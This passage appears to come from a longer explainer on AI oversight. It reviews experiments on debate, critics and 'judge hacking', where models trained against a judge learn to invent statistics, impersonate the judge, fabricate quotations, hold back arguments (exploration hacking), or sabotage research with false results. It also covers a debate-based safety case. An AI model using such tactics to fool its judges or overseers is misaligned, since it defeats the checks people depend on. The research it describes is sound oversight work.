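Rewarding two assistants for opposing each other does not give either one knowledge that both lack. If both use the strength of polished metal for a rough rib, neither will point out the mistake, and the engineer may become more confident than she would be with one assistant. Using different models reduces this risk but gives up the even match between two copies of the same model.

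Opposed assistants can also share an interest that competition between them doesn't remove. Suppose the question is which of two ribs to use, and both are unsafe. Each assistant is rewarded for showing that its rib is better, so neither gains by proposing a third design or a delay for testing. The engineer can reduce this problem by allowing "neither" as an answer and rewarding an assistant that proves it, but she can't do the same for a shared interest she hasn't thought of.

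Roger points out that opposed rewards do not guarantee that two AI systems will try to beat each other. Training only strengthens what the systems have already tried, and a system with goals of its own could avoid trying good arguments for a side it wants to lose. Both debaters might do this on the few questions that matter most to them. Training would eventually discourage this behavior, but perhaps only after the engineer had approved something dangerous. The same risk applies to a single consultant, and it is greater for collaborating assistants, because their agreement ends the discussion.

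### Choosing an arrangement

The engineer should first ask whether she can test the claim herself. If an assistant offers a formal proof or an input that makes a program fail, she can check it directly, and an opposing assistant adds little. An opposing assistant also adds little if the claim depends on many judgments, a few wrong ones would not change it, and she can check a random sample of them.

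When a judge can't test a claim, a single assistant makes sense if it has a good record on similar steps and she has no reason to think it would deceive her. She should then admit that she is deferring to it, and spend her time measuring its record instead of reading its explanations. Two honest assistants that try to settle their differences may do better than either alone, particularly if she can't follow the argument. Their agreement should count for less if they are copies of the same model.

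Debate between two assistants is worth the extra effort when the person judging suspects that an assistant might mislead her and she can follow the dispute. It suits questions whose deciding evidence is buried in records that an opponent can quote, and long arguments that a single mistake would invalidate. She should keep the speeches short, have several judges with different backgrounds vote separately, and sometimes check a step thoroughly even when neither side has objected to it. If neither assistant can explain its reasons, the second one only gives her another recommendation.

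## What happens when systems are trained against the assisted judge

Most of the experiments described so far measured how often a judge was right about a fixed set of answers or arguments. In process supervision, the judge's verdicts are also rewards that train the system, so the steps it proposes next month will resemble the ones she approved this month. An engineer whose AI critic helps her judge nearly every rib correctly today may do much worse after the system has spent months learning what she and the critic let through.

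### How a small error rate grows

Suppose the engineer and her critic together pass only 2 per cent of unsound steps. If the system tries 50 unsound steps, and her mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent.

If an assisted judge passes 2 per cent of wrong steps, the chance that at least one gets through is 98 per cent after 200 tries. A better critic that cut her pass rate to 0.2 per cent would lower the chance to about 10 per cent after 50 tries, but it would be 86 per cent after 1,000, and a training run can include far more than that.

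Approving one bad rib does little harm unless the system can repeat the mistake. Suppose that of 1,000 proposed ribs, 500 are sound and 500 are unsound. The engineer approves half of the sound ribs and rejects all the unsound ones except one, whose notes describe its weak corner as reinforced. This trick always fools her. Her unsound-step pass rate is 0.2 per cent. In a crude model of training, the system's next proposals have the same mix as the ribs she has just approved. Sound ribs outnumber the trick by 500 to 1 at first, but the ratio halves each round, and after nine rounds the trick is more common than sound work. Her unsound-step pass rate reaches 100 per cent after a single round, because every unsound rib then uses the trick.

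The trick spreads because she approves it more often than she approves good work. If her critic helped her approve 75 per cent of sound ribs, the trick would need 22 rounds to overtake them, and if she approved them all, it would never spread. Helping her approve more sound steps therefore slows judge hacking as well as raising the ceiling. Real training is riskier than this model suggests, because a trick that works on every drawing may be much easier to learn than good design.

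### People with little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then training a language model to score well with it. The two tasks were answering questions about a long story and writing programs. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

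People then judged answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
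| Questions about a story | Model of people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the answers, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The story model learned to invent statistics and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote wrong programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who could not follow the code wrote three to five tests instead, and the wrong programs could pass them all.

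Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw only its opening, which in more than 85 per cent of cases did not contain enough to settle the question. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

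The original results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but they still illustrate what happens when a reward depends on a judgment that nobody involved has the information to make. The engineer is in a similar position when she rates a rib and neither she nor her assistants can tell how good it is.

### Training debaters and training for checkable answers

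Khan and colleagues had made debaters more persuasive by choosing the best of several arguments, without changing the model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debater itself in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Copies of a small Llama model debated questions about stories that the judge could not read. When the model had written two speeches for the same side, training favoured the one that would leave the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, and it provided the reward without using correct answers.

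Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants that trained to persuade the judge without an opponent became more persuasive without making her more accurate. Letting the judge read separate cases for both answers closed most of the gap with debate, but her accuracy still did not rise as the consultants improved. The debate result is encouraging because the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters trained. However, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. The researchers also told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment did not test whether training would lead a model to propose better answers.

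A different approach trains a system to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used a game between a prover, which solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier, which learns to check the solutions. They found a tension between the prover's performance and the legibility of its solutions. This resembles the endorsability ceiling, because a system that must keep its work readable gives up some of its ability.

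*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by dividing the work. One model learns only to find correct solutions, and a translator learns to rewrite them in a form the verifier can check. A theorem shows that the game's stable outcomes are exactly the translators that are both faithful to the original solution and checkable, and in experiments the performance loss disappeared. For the engineer, one system would design the rib and another would explain it. But Kirchner and colleagues relied on known answers during training and left training with few or no known answers to later work. The verifier also learned along with the prover, whereas an engineer's judgment changes slowly.

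### A frozen judge and a stronger system

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation that worries people. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts provide the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems like those in a demanding American school competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

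In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic that argued against it. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles could first reason privately, and the judge did not see that reasoning. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

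| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic in training | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the researchers note that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer who has no correct answers cannot see the peak and stop training there. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

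The team measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the wrong solutions she accepts and rejects. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, which gives her an MCC of 0.69. If the system learns to make everything sound convincing, so that she accepts 680 correct and 240 wrong solutions, the share she accepts rises from 69 to 92 per cent while her MCC falls to 0.29. In the baseline, reward rose and MCC fell in the same way. With the critic, the MCC held steady for much longer.

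The baseline model used crude tricks, inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver did not develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

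### What it took to keep the game balanced

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because longer critiques swayed the judge. The team then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate without such restrictions will normally end in judge hacking.

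A critic limited to 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle error, and the judge may need that explanation most when the work is hardest to follow.

The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. One version of the instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to find the strongest case against the solution. The solver also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and solved the problems instead. Instructing an assistant to be honest is therefore not enough if training rewards something else.

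The team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations and claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Adding a rebuttal by the solver raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level that the stronger judge had reached with one critique. But the solver's rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from the careful exchange of reasons that debate is meant to produce.

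Other ways of making the judge's task easier failed. Asking her to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Requiring numbered steps of limited length gave lower accuracy, which then fell quickly. The researchers suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Two further experiments suggest why judge hacking is hard to prevent. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, gains from rewarding correct answers carried over poorly to new problems, but the skill of convincing the judge carried over much better. This may be because the judge can make the same error on every problem, while the mathematical skill needed varies. The team also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. Better critics will not help much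 if the judge can't follow their arguments or won't change her mind.

### Where other experiments differ

Three other experiments from 2026 had more mixed results. Kenton and colleagues discuss one of them, in which another team trained both a solver and a critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for debate training that uses fewer resources. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models against judges without a critic.

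| Experiment | System under pressure | Judge | Help for the judge | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Smaller Gemini, reasoning at length | Critic in training, at most 150 words | Accuracy rose and held, and so did the quality of verdicts |
| The other debate team | Qwen model with 30 billion parameters | Smaller Llama model, or the same Qwen model | Critic in training | Accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions |
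| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, selected but not trained | Open models giving one-word verdicts | Critic, with or without selection | A critic usually raised accuracy, but selecting its best critiques added almost nothing |
| Wang | Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, giving one-word verdicts | None | Judges accepted more answers, but accuracy did not clearly rise |

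In the other debate team's runs, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after first agreeing with it. Accuracy could still rise, because a correct solution still gave the solver its best chance of approval, even when that chance was small. The critic's hacking lowered the sound-step pass rate, which would make an overseer discard good steps, whereas the solver's hacking in the DeepMind baseline raised the unsound-step pass rate. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team limited how long its model could reason and used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve from the start, while their own model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. Their critic also dominated early runs when it had no word limit, so the limit probably explains part of the difference.

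Arcadia Alignment avoided training altogether. For each question it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. The judge scored the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side drew several attempts and kept its best one. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge's score, the chance of ending with the solution ranked r after n draws is

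(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and 10 random draws, the judge's favourite is selected 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. On programming and formal-proof tasks, selecting for an unassisted judge's approval eventually picked solutions that she rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding a critic removed most of this problem. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

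Arcadia found that an ordinary critic was almost as useful as one selected for its effect on the judge. The DeepMind team found that critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit over the judge alone. The most likely explanation for the difference is that selection works on one question at a time, while a solver in training can learn a fixed critic's habits, or a trick such as impersonating the judge, and use what it learned on every later problem. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot show tricks spreading in this way. Its main experiments also used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

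Wang asked whether judge hacking depends on the judge's ability or on the gap in ability between the judge and the system being trained. Engels and colleagues had built their model of oversight around such a gap, and Kenton and colleagues describe hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the system. Wang trained small models on grade-school problems, using 12 pairings of model and judge. In one pairing, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell. Even the strongest judge approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

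Before training, Wang measured how often each judge scored a right answer above a wrong one. The better a judge did on this test, the less the model had fooled it by the end of training (a rank correlation of −0.69). In the two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the model whose judge was further ahead of it fooled that judge sooner, contrary to the gap theory. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and the only judge smaller than the model in training could solve the problems about as well as that model. A judge's size did not reliably predict how much it would be fooled either. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different developers, ended up between 37 and 85 per cent of the way from their initial error rate to accepting every wrong answer.

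Wang also trained both models with correct answers as the reward. The larger one improved by about 5 percentage points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when it was trained against them. The smaller one made no detectable gain, so its lack of progress may reflect the short training. These results suggest choosing a judge by how well she tells good work from bad, and measuring that again during training. The debate experiments concern how much a critic can slow the decline. Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks its claims, but training can change both conditions.

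### What a safety argument would have to show

A judge who stays accurate under training is only one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out the other parts for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre.

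The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays that well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

For the first claim, developers have to show that training has converged, meaning neither side can do much better by changing its approach. Kenton and colleagues tested solvers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side improved consistently, and the two did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. But training can also converge on a poor strategy, and the critic's difficulty in convincing the judge of the truth is a reason to suspect that better play remained possible.

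Roger raised a more worrying possibility, that a system avoids trying certain arguments so that training never strengthens them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out. One suggestion is to keep the solver fixed and continue training the critic. If the solver's reward hardly falls, the solver was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues stress that stronger exploration helps only if the judge's verdicts are sound, because a system that searches harder for reward from a bad judge will find more ways to fool her.

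The second claim depends on the protocol and requires that the people who supply the ground judgments have few systematic biases. Buhl and colleagues base the sketch on prover-estimator debate, which they hope avoids obfuscated arguments. But in this protocol, unlike in cross-examination, a prover could define the same word differently in separate subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

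The third claim must hold even for systems that behave well in training but differently in use. The sketch's solution is to keep training the agent with debate on its real work. This is possible only if a few mistakes between updates are tolerable, which the fourth claim also requires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, or about ten errors. If sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of that many in one run is below one in a million. If it takes only five, the chance is about 97 per cent. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile system had chosen it. But a system with a low average error rate could still save its errors for one important run, so the argument holds only if each run is also isolated from the others.

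This reasoning fails for high-stakes steps. If a single unsound rib can bring down an aircraft, the engineer can't rely on a low average error rate and fix mistakes later. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind, and they offer the sketch mainly to show what is missing.

### Steps without known answers

Kenton and colleagues did not train on the correct answers, so developers could already use the same procedure on research plans or bracket designs. Some of the lessons should carry over. A system will learn to do whatever the judge rewards, the tricks it learns fastest will be those that work on every question, and rewards will override instructions to be honest. Developers can also see without an answer key when a critic is winning nearly every debate, and can limit that critic.

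They could not measure whether the judge is right, however, and much of the evidence for debate training consists of such measurements. A rise in the share of approved steps might mean better steps or a worse judge. Shrinking assessments are a possible warning, but with the weakened judge they shrank in every version of the experiment, including those where debate helped. The judge's task would also change. The judge in the DeepMind experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and so still had to work out the answer after finding a flaw in the reasoning. An overseer who judges steps can reject the flawed inference at once, which may make debate easier.

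Criticism is harder to judge in tasks where no fact settles whether it matters. The DeepMind critic complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and rarely won a majority of votes that way. A critic of a research plan could always find something unclear, and nobody could point to a correct answer to show that the complaint was trivial. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones in such tasks. Short-sighted training like MONA would not solve this problem.

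The slow reviews that would check a critic are also the engineer's best remaining check on the system, but the ribs reviewed must come from its current proposals, because a critic that catches every flaw she planted before training may miss flaws the system has learned to produce during training. If the slow reviews find more unsound ribs among those she approved than they did at the start, she should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the system, because further training will make those ribs more common.
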